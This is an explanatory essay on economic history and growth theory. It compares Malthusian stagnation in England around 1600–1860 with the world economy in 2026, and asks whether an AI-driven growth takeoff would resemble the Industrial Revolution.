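# Malthusian Stagnation and Modern Growth as Starting Points for an Economic Takeoff

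## An agrarian economy in 1700 and the world economy in 2026

An economic takeoff is a lasting rise in the rate at which an economy grows. The best-known case is the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and in time brought sustained growth to much of the world. Before it, economies grew slowly, and when output did rise, population tended to rise too and absorb most of the gain. Some economists and forecasters now take seriously the possibility of a second takeoff, in which artificial intelligence (AI) would do much of the work that people do today. It would start from faster growth, since the world economy in 2026 already grows by roughly three percent a year. The question is whether an acceleration from that starting point would resemble one that began from near-stagnation.

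### Three things that can grow

"Growth" can refer to an increase in at least three quantities, which need not move together. Total output is the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces in a year (gross domestic product for a country, gross world product for the planet). Output per person is total output divided by the population, and it is close to what people mean by average income. Productivity is output for given amounts of land, labour and capital. Economists cannot observe productivity directly, so they estimate how much of the growth in output comes from extra inputs and attribute the rest to productivity growth.

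Suppose that in a farming valley one percent more workers raises the harvest by 0.6 percent, and one percent more land raises it by 0.4 percent, so the land elasticity is 0.4. Over a generation, better seed and crop rotation raise productivity by 6 percent, and the population, all of whom farm, grows by 10 percent. The valley has no more land to clear, which makes land a fixed factor, an input that cannot increase as the economy grows. The harvest then rises by about 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 percent, but 10 percent more people share it, so each has only about 2 percent more. The valley's growth is therefore about 12 percent measured by total output, 2 percent by output per person, and 6 percent by productivity.

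If the population had grown by 15 percent instead, the harvest would have risen by about 15 percent and output per person would have stayed the same, even though farmers had improved their methods just as much. Something like this normally happens in a Malthusian economy, where higher income itself raises population. Flat income before industrialization is therefore weak evidence that technology was not improving.

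### Doubling times, growth modes and explosive growth

Small differences in growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times, the number of years in which total output doubles if the rate holds. At a yearly growth rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), or roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. An economy growing at 0.1 percent a year doubles in about 693 years. At 1 percent it takes 70 years, and at 3 percent a little over 23. Over a seventy-year lifetime, total output would barely change in the first economy, double once in the second and double three times in the third.

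The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "growth mode" for a long period in which the typical growth rate, and therefore the doubling time, stays roughly constant. Farming was one mode and industry is another. He describes long-run history as a sequence of these modes with comparatively quick transitions between them. The main rival account is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so that each doubling tends to take less time than the one before (and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date). AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) points out that someone who believes in modes should expect slower growth than the hyperbolic account implies while the present mode lasts, but should also allow for a new and perhaps much faster mode.

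The fast case is usually called explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define it as a year in which gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. That is growth of 30 percent or more, about ten times the rate typical today, and it implies a doubling time of a little over two and a half years. The comparison with the highest earlier value is meant to exclude recoveries. On the IMF's figures, for instance, world output per person rose by 5.7 percent in 2021, but because it had fallen by 3.9 percent in 2020, it ended up only about 1.6 percent above its 2019 level.

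### The two baselines

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The World Bank's (2026) figures are 2.9 percent for 2025 and 2.5 percent for 2026. Most of the gap exists because the IMF's headline rate weights countries by purchasing power, which gives poorer and faster-growing countries a larger share of the total. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also reports growth at market exchange rates, which lowers its figures for the two years from 3.4 and 3.1 percent to 2.9 and 2.6 percent, close to the World Bank's.

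Population accounts for less than a third of this growth. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, puts population growth at 0.83 percent in 2026 and projects a fall to 0.5 percent by 2046. Income is measured here in international dollars, which Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2026) explains are adjusted for inflation and for differences in the cost of living between countries. According to RNA News' *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady*, world output per person rose from just above 11,000 international dollars in 1994 to about 21,000 in 2024, at 2021 prices, an average increase of about 2.1 percent a year. FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025) counts 916 million people working in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023, or 26.1 percent of the world's workers.

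England had no statistical office in the early eighteenth century, so the figures in its column of the table below are round numbers, consistent with reconstructions by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Stephen Broadberry. Some of these figures are for Britain as a whole.

| | England, about 1700–1760 | World, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total output, per year | about 0.7% | 3.5% (2025), 3.1% (2026, forecast) |
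| Population growth, per year | 0.3–0.4% | 0.8% |
| Growth of output per person, per year | about 0.3% | 2.5% (2025) |
| Income per person, international dollars at 2021 prices | roughly 3,000 | about 21,000 (2024) |
| Share of workers in farming | just under 40% | 26% (2023) |

World output grows about five times as fast as England's did around 1700. At the 2025 rate it doubles in about 20 years, compared with about a century for England. The gap in the growth of output per person is wider, about eightfold, because population growth made up half or more of England's growth but makes up only about a quarter of the world's. A claim that AI would start from a much faster-growing economy therefore needs to specify whether it refers to total output or output per person.

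The figures in the farming row are not directly comparable, because Our World in Data's British shares for 1300 to 1800 are shares of the whole labour force, including people without work, while modern shares cover only people in employment. Older estimates for England around 1700 are also well above 40 percent. Even so, England had already moved a good part of its workforce off the land before the Industrial Revolution began. By the FAO's count, farming still employs 46 percent of workers in Africa, a larger share than in England around 1700 on the newer estimates.

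A bigger problem is that the comparison is between one country and the whole world. England in 1700 was among the richest economies, and the world as a whole was poorer and more rural. Its closer modern counterparts are today's leading economies, which grow more slowly than the world does. The IMF's October figures, as ABC News reports them, put growth in 2025 at 2.0 percent for the advanced economies, 5 percent for China and 7.7 percent for India. Much of the difference is catch-up growth, the fast growth of poorer countries as they adopt technology already in use elsewhere. Per person, the IMF's April estimate for the advanced economies in 2025 was 1.6 percent. If the question is how fast new technology raises income in countries with nobody ahead to copy from, the modern baseline is nearer to 1.6 percent than to 3.5, and the gap with 1700 narrows to about fivefold.

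The modern baseline already includes some effects of AI. The IMF's economists think the boom in AI investment is offsetting the damage from high oil and gas prices in 2026. They also find that growth is increasingly concentrated, with 32 countries accounting for 95 percent of it, down from 54 in the April report. World growth was still lower in 2026 than in 2025, so AI's effect has so far been more visible in where growth happens than in the total.

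### What it would mean for one takeoff to resemble another

Two accelerations might be alike in size (how far the growth rate rises), in duration (how long it takes to go from the first useful machines to the new rate), or in smoothness. A growth rate can rise gradually over decades, jump from one level to another, or surge and fall back while some industries grow much faster than the rest. Speed refers to size and duration together, and shape refers to the path the growth rate takes from the old level to the new one.

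Accelerations of the same size can have different shapes. Two economies could both go from 3 percent annual growth to 30 percent within thirty years. In the first, the rate climbs by the same amount each year. In the second, it stays at 3 percent for twenty-nine years and jumps to 30 percent in the thirtieth. The first economy ends up about ninety times as large as it began, and the second about three times. People in the first economy would also have had much more warning. A forecaster who gets the size of an acceleration right from the historical record may still be badly wrong about its shape.

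The starting point could also affect how long a takeoff takes without affecting how high growth finally goes. A country that already has capital and functioning markets might adopt a new technology sooner than eighteenth-century England could, which would shorten the takeoff. A ceiling on growth, if there is one, might be the same wherever the economy begins.

### Who uses the Industrial Revolution as a guide to AI

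Erdil and Besiroglu use the analogy mainly to indicate size, asking whether AI could speed up growth by about a factor of ten, "similarly to how the Industrial Revolution accelerated global growth". They mainly argue that AI would turn labour into something an economy can build more of by investing, as it now builds machines. More output would then pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output and more research. They examine nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and conclude that none of them rules out explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn that any such forecast applies growth models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

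Two earlier estimates that they review show how much the answer depends on method. Hanson's 2001 paper used almost no historical evidence. He added machine intelligence to a standard growth model and found that growth rose from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which he assumed was 40 percent. Tom Davidson, in 2021, relied much more on the historical record. He argued that growth sped up for most of history because a larger economy supported more people and more new ideas, until the demographic transition, the shift after which richer societies have fewer children, broke that feedback loop around 1900. AI could restore the loop. Davidson gave explosive growth this century a probability of 30 percent, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

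AI Impacts, a project that studies questions about the future of AI, distinguishes using the Industrial Revolution as a yardstick from using it as evidence. If the growth of that period was a highly improbable break from earlier trends, then something specific to the period must have caused it, most obviously its new technologies, and a new technology would sometimes be able to shift the growth of the whole world on its own. The premise is doubtful, because the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend in the project's own plot of gross world product against doubling time, which it calls very crude. If that is right, the period gives little support to the idea that a single invention can change the trend, and more to people like Davidson, who extrapolate the acceleration itself. AI Impacts has not settled on a view.

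*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the IMF's magazine, treats AI as a general purpose technology, one with many uses that raises productivity across the economy, and looks at how long earlier ones took to do so. Steam power arrived in Britain in the late eighteenth century, but Crafts found that it raised productivity only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were such a small part of the economy. Computers took less time, and Kishtainy thinks AI may take less still, though it may not be fast enough to meet the most optimistic projections. Much of the economy consists of physical work, such as cutting hair and looking after toddlers, that software alone cannot do. Kishtainy also considers who gains. Early in the Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and the two began to rise together only after the middle of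 the nineteenth century.

The difference between 1700 and 2026 matters more for some of these uses than for others. Kishtainy's argument about steam would hold in any economy where a new technology starts in a few small industries, whatever the growth rate. Davidson's depends heavily on the starting conditions, because it holds only if population growth drove the earlier acceleration, and in 1700 population growth also kept people poor.

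## How population growth kept incomes low before industrialization

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that improvements in living standards tend to undo themselves. Suppose that farmers in a district adopt a better plough. Each worker produces more, so wages rise. Better-paid families have more children, or fewer of their children die, and a generation later the district has more workers. It has no more land, though, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and wages fall. They keep falling until the population stops growing, by which time they are back to their original level.

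Malthus described two checks through which income affects population growth, a preventive check on births and a positive check on deaths. Whelan (2021), in *Before Growth*, illustrates the preventive check with Britain, where people tended to marry late because they first saved enough to support a family, so higher wages could mean earlier marriages and more children. On the positive check, Malthus wrote that "the actual distresses of some of the lower classes" left parents unable to feed and look after their children properly. Whelan considers the evidence for the preventive check before the Industrial Revolution fairly weak, and the evidence for the positive check stronger. Income and survival are still linked. In 2018 life expectancy was below 50 in some of the poorest countries and typically above 80 in the richest. Malthus's argument needs only one of the checks to work, because it requires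 only that births minus deaths rise with income.

### The textbook model

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin*, start their study of England from a standard version of the model, in which output depends on productivity, land and labour:

Y = A Z^a L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, A is productivity, Z is land, L is the number of workers, and a is the land elasticity, which lies between 0 and 1. Doubling both land and labour doubles output. With a = 0.5, doubling labour alone raises output by only 41 percent.

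The amount of land was fixed, but its use changed with the population. After the Black Death struck England in 1348, farmers turned cropland over to grazing, which needs more land and fewer workers. When the population grew again, they ploughed more land, some of it poorer, and worked each hectare harder. For a given level of productivity, each extra worker therefore added less to output. Bouscasse and colleagues compare this to an ice cream business with a single machine, where each additional worker adds less than the one before.

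If employers compete for workers, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

W = (1 − a) A (Z/L)^a

With a = 0.5, a 1 percent increase in the number of workers lowers the wage by about half a percent, and doubling the number lowers it by 29 percent. The wage is a constant fraction of output per worker, so wages and average income rise and fall together. The rest of output goes to landowners as rent. By the same formula, wages rise when the number of workers falls. In England, real wages rose substantially between 1300 and 1450, when repeated plagues halved the population.

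The model also assumes that population growth, n, rises with income per person, y. "Subsistence" in this model means the level of income at which the population neither grows nor shrinks. This level may be well above what the human body needs to survive (Galor 2005, *Unified Growth Theory*).

### Steady progress with flat income

Now let productivity grow at a steady rate g, and let workers make up a constant share of the population. For small growth rates, output grows at g + (1 − a)n. Subtracting population growth gives the growth of income per person:

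growth of y = g − a n

Income rises when the population grows more slowly than g/a and falls when it grows faster. Because population growth itself depends on income, the economy corrects itself. If income is high, the population grows faster than g/a and pushes income down. If income is low, the population grows too slowly to absorb the gains in productivity, and income rises. Income settles at the level where

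n = g/a

From then on, income per person is constant because output grows at g + (1 − a)g/a = g/a, the same rate as population. This is why population growth of 15 percent (6/0.4) left income per person unchanged in the farming valley described earlier.

If productivity grows by 0.2 percent a year and the land elasticity is 0.5, population and output both grow by 0.4 percent a year and double in about 174 years, while income per person stays constant. A second case has the same productivity growth, but population no longer responds to income and stays constant.

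| Growth per year | Population responds to income | Population stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Population | 0.4% | 0% |
| Total output | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Income per person | 0% | 0.2% |

Income per person now rises by about half in two centuries and doubles in about 350 years. Total output grows half as fast as before because the workforce no longer grows. Technical progress is the same in both columns, but the economy with a growing workforce has faster growth in total output and slower growth in income per person.

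Income can rise even while the population grows. If the population grew by 0.4 percent a year whatever people earned, income would stay flat at first, but any increase in productivity growth would then raise income growth permanently. With productivity growth of 0.5 percent, for example, income would grow by 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 percent a year.

### Why income can stay above subsistence

In the Malthusian case, income is flat at a level above subsistence. At subsistence, births would only match deaths, so the population would not grow and rising productivity would push income up. People have to be somewhat better off than that for the population to grow by g/a every year.

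How much better off people become depends on how strongly population growth responds to income. Suppose that n = 0.02 × (y/s − 1), where s is subsistence income, so that population grows 2 percent a year when income is twice subsistence. In the example above, population growth of 0.4 percent then requires an income 20 percent above subsistence. If productivity growth doubles to 0.4 percent a year, population growth has to reach 0.8 percent, and income settles 40 percent above subsistence. People end up about a sixth richer than before, but then their income stops rising. Because long-run income depends on the growth rate of productivity and not its level, income falls back to subsistence if productivity stops growing, however advanced the technology has become.

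A single invention therefore brings no lasting gain in income. If productivity rises once by 10 percent, income at first rises by 10 percent too. The population then grows until it is 21 percent larger, which cancels the gain.

In Whelan's version of the model, the birth rate is constant and the death rate falls as income rises. A deadlier environment in this model raises income in the long run, because the population shrinks until the survivors are well enough off for births to match deaths again. A higher birth rate lowers income. Malthus made a similar argument against England's poor laws, which assisted the poor. He thought they encouraged people to marry and have children without adding to the food supply.

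### Denser populations, similar incomes

If Malthus was right, technical progress in agrarian societies should have mainly increased the population, and the broad record fits this. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, describes a rise from 10,000 foragers to 200 million farmers, and argues that between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE better technology led to more people rather than better lives. Galor, using estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, finds that world income per person grew about 0.05 percent a year between 1000 and 1820, or about 50 percent over the whole period.

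Economic historians disagree about whether living standards rose before industrialization. Gregory Clark argues in *The Logic of the Malthusian* that average living standards in the agrarian economies of 1800 were, if anything, worse than those of our remote ancestors. Maddison estimates that average income in western Europe more than doubled between the year 1 and 1820.

Slow progress alone could also produce nearly flat incomes, so a better test compares places with different technology. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, do this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. On the Malthusian account, countries with better technology or better land should have had more people per square kilometre but roughly the same income. Comparing technology with population density directly could mislead, because a larger population may produce more inventions. Ashraf and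 Galor therefore use the number of years since the people of each country took up farming as a proxy for technology, reasoning that early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and other technologies. As a further check, they predict when farming began from the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in the region, which populations thousands of years later could not have affected.

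Across 147 countries in 1500, population density was about 1.1 percent higher for each one percent increase in years of farming, and about 0.6 percent higher for each one percent increase in land productivity. These estimates account for latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and differences between continents. For the 96 countries where Ashraf and Galor can use the wild species to predict when farming began, the estimated effect of farming history rises to 2.1 percent.

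Income figures for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. In that group, one percent more years of farming raised population density by 1.34 percent and income by 0.16 percent. One percent higher land productivity raised density by 0.58 percent and income by 0.04 percent. Neither effect on income is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Migration could produce the same pattern. If people moved to wherever technology was best, they would have crowded into the advanced regions until incomes were equal everywhere. But progress in one region would then have raised incomes in all of them, and Ashraf and Galor find no sign of this. Countries whose technology advanced more between 1000 BCE and the year 1 had larger increases in density over the next thousand years, but their incomes did not rise more than other countries' did, and incomes did not rise overall. This evidence is helpful, but the income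 test covers only 26 countries.

The income results are weaker than the density results in other ways too. The margin of error around the 0.16 percent effect extends to about 0.4 percent, which is much smaller than the effect on density but not negligible. The finding also depends on the adjustment for continents. In the raw figures for 1500, denser countries tended to be richer (a correlation of 0.73), and so did countries with a longer history of farming (0.56). Ashraf and Galor regard the link between farming history and income as spurious because it disappears once they allow for continents. But if technology differed between continents, the adjustment also removes some of the variation that the test needs. The small range of incomes does favour the theory. Maddison's highest figure for 1500 is less than three times the lowest, while density varied more than a thousandfold across the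 larger set of countries with population figures.

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, objects to the population data. Most of them come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they had sometimes "pulled the figures out of the sky." Guinnane considers the figures before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. For example, McEvedy and Jones gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. They also often inferred a population from the kind of economy they thought a place had, which is a particular problem for testing Malthus's theory. If they assumed that advanced farming supported dense populations, a statistical link between farming and population density may reflect their assumption.

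For many parts of the world, the atlas has figures only for whole regions. Ashraf and Galor estimate figures for the modern countries in these regions by assuming the same density throughout each region. When Guinnane drops these countries, the effect on density remains statistically significant but its size changes greatly. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size, though the circularity in the atlas casts some doubt on both.

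Other researchers have tested for the loop directly by estimating how quickly incomes return to normal after a disturbance. In VoxEU's *Taking Malthus Seriously*, Madsen, Robertson and Ye use data on 17 European countries between 900 and 1870 and find that incomes closed 2 to 3 percent of the gap from their normal level each year. They report that half of the gap closed in 11 to 12 years, although a rate of 2 to 3 percent would normally imply 23 to 35 years. Both ranges are far below earlier estimates of several centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that closing half of the gap took more than a century in England.

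When population responds slowly to income, incomes still return to the same long-run level, but they can depart from it for long periods. DeLong, in *Hoisted from the Archives*, quotes a critic who rejects the idea that ordinary people's incomes stood still and points to cycles lasting several centuries, including a long rise in Greece and Rome between about 700 BCE and 150 CE. Such episodes would refute a model in which population adjusts within a generation or two, but they are compatible with slower adjustment, where modest progress can keep incomes high for a few centuries before population growth catches up.

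### Progress that income figures miss

In the example with productivity growth of 0.2 percent a year, productivity after 500 years would be 2.7 times its original level and population 7.4 times, but income per person would be unchanged. Ashraf and Galor conclude that the long stagnation of incomes "masked a dynamism" in technology and population.

Part of the later rise in income growth therefore occurred because population growth stopped absorbing productivity gains. Suppose that productivity growth rises from 0.2 to 1 percent a year and that the population stops growing after the demographic transition. Income growth then rises from zero to 1 percent. Faster productivity growth accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the increase. The other 0.2 points come from productivity growth that had previously gone into supporting more people. Someone who looked only at incomes would see growth start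 from zero and miss that productivity was already growing, at a fifth of the later rate.

The end of the population response could not have produced modern growth by itself. Unless the population shrinks, ending the response can add no more to income growth than the old rate of productivity growth, which was low. But Galor also asks whether sustained growth would have been possible without the demographic transition. In this model, that depends on how fast a population can grow. If productivity grew 1 percent a year and population still responded to income, population growth would rise to 2 percent and income would level off again. If populations cannot grow faster than 3 percent a year, income can keep growing only if productivity growth exceeds 1.5 percent.

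An acceleration that starts in 2026 would get almost no help from less population pressure on land. Richer societies have already been through the demographic transition, and land matters much less to output than it did. With a land elasticity of 0.05, for instance, and population growth of 0.8 percent a year, this pressure would reduce income growth by only 0.04 percentage points a year. AI would therefore have to raise income growth in some other way.

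## What the English record shows about the starting point and the pace

In the Malthusian model, technology can improve for centuries while incomes stay flat. English wage records and usable population estimates go back to the thirteenth century, so there is unusually good evidence on whether England was in that state when industrialization began. If England was already growing, the Industrial Revolution accelerated growth rather than starting it, which would make it a closer precedent for an economy that already grows by three percent a year.

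### Reading productivity from wages and population

Nobody in medieval England measured total output. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore infer productivity from two things that left better records: the daily wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population. They start from the wage equation of the Malthusian model, which in growth rates becomes

productivity growth = wage growth + a × growth in the number of workers

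where a is again the land elasticity. If the number of workers grows by 10 percent in a decade and wages stay the same, productivity growth must have offset the extra pressure on land. With a = 0.5, productivity grew by about 5 percent.

To use the equation, Bouscasse and colleagues need a value for a. Comparing wages with population could mislead, because in a Malthusian economy wages also influence population. The Black Death avoids this problem because wage changes did not cause the plague deaths. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. Wages rose by about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in population. Part of that rise came through capital, such as buildings, tools and livestock. When land is plentiful, capital earns more, so people keep more of it per worker, which raises wages further. After allowing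 for this, they put the land elasticity at 0.54. They get very similar results when they estimate it from the whole period.

England's population and real wages were almost the same in the 1630s as around 1300. In between, the population had halved and recovered, while wages had risen and fallen back. If productivity had grown by even 2 percent a decade, it would have nearly doubled by 1630, and the same number of workers would have earned far more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level that the earlier relationship between population and wages would have implied. Their main estimate is that productivity grew by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860, or roughly 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year.

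The estimate of zero growth is precise only to within about 1 percent a decade, which leaves room for very slow progress, such as the 0.4 percent a decade that the economist Michael Kremer's world population figures would imply for 1200 to 1500. The starting date is also approximate. The simplest version of the estimate gives a 59 percent probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent probability that it began before 1680, although the more detailed versions strongly favour 1600. Research on occupations also supports an early date, since the share of workers in farming held steady in the sixteenth century and began a long fall around 1600.

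The date of 1810 is different because Bouscasse and colleagues chose it in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution. Their estimates can show that productivity grew faster on average after 1810 than before, but not whether it sped up suddenly or gradually.

If growth began around 1600, some explanations for it rely on events that came too late. Douglass North and Barry Weingast credited the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown and, in their view, made property more secure. Bouscasse and colleagues look to earlier changes, such as the Reformation, the spread of printing, and the growth of foreign trade. Trade probably helped London grow from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Bouscasse and colleagues' measure of productivity includes the effects of institutions, trade and colonial exploitation as well as technology. If employers gradually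 lost the power to hold wages down, that would also look like productivity growth.

### How slowly wages returned to normal

Population strongly affected wages in England, as the response to the Black Death shows, but wages only weakly affected population. Real daily wages rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that this raised population growth by only about 3 percentage points a decade.

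Daily wages may exaggerate how much better off people became. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that people worked far fewer days a year after the Black Death, returned to the old level by the early seventeenth century, and then worked more than ever before. On their figures, annual incomes rose by only 70 percent between 1270 and 1440, and this smaller rise added about 5 percentage points a decade to population growth. Population therefore appears more responsive to annual income than to daily wages, but the response is still weak.

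Together, the two effects determine how quickly wages returned to normal after a disturbance. If people always worked the same number of days, about 2 percent of the gap closed each decade, and closing half the gap took 356 years. The rate rises to about 6 percent, and the time falls to 115 years, if days worked varied as Humphries and Weisdorf believe. Earlier estimates of the time to close half the gap in England range from 107 to 431 years. All imply a far slower return than Madsen, Robertson and Ye found for Europe as a whole.

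Suppose that a run of inventions raises wages to 50 percent above normal and then ends. With a half-life of 115 years, wages are still about 22 percent above normal after 115 years and 11 percent above after 230. With a half-life of 356 years, they take 356 years to fall to 22 percent above normal. Several generations could live in an economy that was returning to its old standard of living without seeing much sign of the decline.

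If inventions keep raising productivity, wages can stay high indefinitely. Using the estimates that allow for days worked, Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 3 percent a decade would eventually double wages relative to an economy with no progress, and 6 percent would quadruple them. Gains of that size make the model compatible with long periods of prosperity such as those of ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic.

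The evidence for the response is not strong. When Bouscasse and colleagues assume that days of work were constant, the margin of error on their estimate of the response includes zero. They can rule out zero only when they use the contested figures for days worked.

### Coal and the falling importance of land

The land elasticity began to fall around 1760. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it went from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860, while the capital elasticity rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and the labour elasticity from 0.23 to 0.36.

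Land rents are evidence that English output came to depend less on land. In the model, each input earns a share of output equal to its elasticity, so if the elasticities stay the same, total rent grows in step with total wages. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Even if wages had not risen, the wage bill would have more than tripled, and with constant elasticities rents would have too. Rents rose only modestly, even though England had many more workers and much more capital on the same amount of land. Landowners' share of output therefore fell, which in the model means land's elasticity fell too.

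The main reason was coal. In 1560, draught animals, human muscle and firewood supplied almost nine tenths of the energy used in England and Wales, according to figures by the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. All three needed land to grow fodder, food or trees. Energy use rose about elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, but energy from sources other than coal rose only 72 percent. By 1850, coal supplied 92 percent of the total. A steam engine could do the work of horses without taking up pasture. Food production also became a smaller part of the economy, which further reduced the importance of land.

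This change has a large effect on the productivity estimates for two reasons. First, England's population grew by about 10 percent a decade between 1740 and 1860. To keep wages level, productivity has to grow by about 5.4 percent a decade with a land elasticity of 0.54, but by only 2.9 percent with an elasticity of 0.29. Second, labour's share of output rose. In the model, a rise from 0.23 to 0.36 increases wages by more than half even if output per worker stays the same. Holding the elasticities constant means attributing both effects to faster productivity growth, which raises the estimate for the period after 1810 from 5 to 16 percent a decade.

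| Version of the estimate | Productivity growth per decade, 1600–1800 | Productivity growth per decade, after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land elasticity falls after 1760 (main estimate) | 2% | 5% |
| Same, with changes in days worked | 3% | 6% |
| Land elasticity constant | 3% | 16% |
| Land elasticity constant, capital left out | 4% | 19% |

Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the shift away from land could also be described as productivity growth, depending on how detailed a model one wants. Steam power was, after all, an invention. But the distinction matters for anyone who wants to use the period as a precedent. On the main estimate, a large part of the acceleration came from removing one severe bottleneck, while the annual rate of general improvement in methods rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. A later technology would have to remove a similarly important bottleneck to have the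 same effect.

The fall in the land elasticity further weakened the Malthusian feedback between wages and population. In the version of the model with changing days of work, the elasticity falls to 0.22 by 1860, and the half-life of a disturbance to wages rises to 240 years. Productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would then have raised wages eighteenfold in the long run, even if population had kept responding to income as before. The demographic transition may therefore have been less necessary for sustained growth than the simpler model suggests.

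The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful because, taken literally, they imply that English workers received less than a quarter of output in 1760. If land and labour were harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes, land's share of income would be lower, leaving more for labour and capital. The timing also depends partly on an assumption, because the data on rents and capital that Bouscasse and colleagues use begin only in 1760, and they hold the elasticities constant before then. Coal already supplied half of the country's energy in 1700, mostly as heat, so land may have been losing importance before 1760. If it was, some of the productivity growth they find in the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries may have been an earlier stage of the same change. The evidence that rents fell far behind wages after 1760 is harder to dismiss.

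### The pace of output growth

Wages and population are indirect evidence about the economy. Other researchers have tried to measure output itself by adding up what farms, workshops and services produced. Their early results suggested a sharp jump in the late eighteenth century, but in the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that much of the jump came from faulty arithmetic.

Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, explain that the standard index of industrial output, which Walther Hoffmann published in 1955, covered only 56 percent of industry. Hoffmann scaled up the weight of every industry in the index to total 100 percent, which almost doubled the weights of cotton and iron. These were the fastest-growing industries of the period and quite unlike the missing ones. Crafts and Harley left the weights of cotton and iron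 unchanged and scaled up only the others, and their estimate of industrial growth was much lower than Hoffmann's.

Their revision also implies that incomes in the middle of the eighteenth century were higher than economic historians had thought, because slower growth could have brought Britain to its nineteenth-century income only from a higher starting level. Some growth must therefore have taken place earlier.

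Broadberry and van Leeuwen later built annual estimates for Great Britain. They found that growth averaged 1.04 percent a year from 1700 to 1830, close to Crafts and Harley's 1.06 percent. The two sets of estimates differ more over shorter periods, mainly because of farming. The table below shows average annual growth, and its last three columns also come from Broadberry and van Leeuwen.

| Period | Total output (Crafts and Harley) | Total output (Broadberry and van Leeuwen) | Industrial output | Population | Output per person |
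|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69% | 0.63% | 0.49% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64% | 0.81% | 1.00% | 0.62% | 0.19% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38% | 1.54% | 2.18% | 0.97% | 0.56% |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90% | 1.69% | 2.59% | 1.43% | 0.25% |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40% | 3.01% | 1.18% | 1.22% |

The growth rate of total output roughly quadrupled, but this took most of a century. Growth in output per person hardly rose until after 1830, because population growth was rising too. Between 1801 and 1830, output per person grew by only 0.25 percent a year, more slowly than in the previous two decades. This figure is sensitive to the choice of end years, and using ten-year averages raises it to 0.42 percent. Dating the Industrial Revolution from output per person alone would place it two generations later than dating it from the figures for industry alone.

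*Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills 2016) estimates the underlying trend in annual figures that run to 1913. Trend growth peaked at 3.0 percent a year in 1842 for industrial output and at 2.3 percent in 1857 for total output, then declined in both. The fitted curves are smooth by construction, so they could not have shown a sudden jump. But the peaks came some sixty to seventy-five years after growth began to pick up around 1780, which agrees with the slow rise in the table.

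Growth stayed low at first because the industries that changed most were small. In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's weights for the last four decades of the eighteenth century, cotton makes up 6.7 percent of industrial output, and iron, steel and machine building 6.5 percent. Industry was about 39 percent of the economy in 1759, so cotton and iron together made up about 5 percent of total output. Even if they had grown by 10 percent a year, they would have added only half a percentage point to the economy's growth. Wool and leather, two much older trades, made up nearly half of industry. By the 1830s and 1840s, cotton and iron accounted for about 30 percent of industry and 11 percent of the economy, enough for their fast growth to noticeably raise growth overall.

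### Why wages stalled

Wages did even worse than output per person. In the series that Bouscasse and colleagues use, real daily wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, and in other series the stall continues a few decades into the nineteenth century. Economic historians call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845. Engels thought that wages stagnated because capitalists took the gains from industry.

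Bouscasse and colleagues offer a Malthusian explanation instead. With productivity growth of 0.2 percent a year and a land elasticity of 0.54, wages can rise only if the population grows more slowly than 0.2/0.54, or about 0.37 percent a year. Britain's population growth was just below that threshold between 1700 and 1760. It then rose to 0.62 percent a year, and to 0.97 percent after 1780, so productivity growth of 0.2 percent could no longer keep wages level. Wages began to rise strongly only in the nineteenth century, when productivity grew faster and land mattered less.

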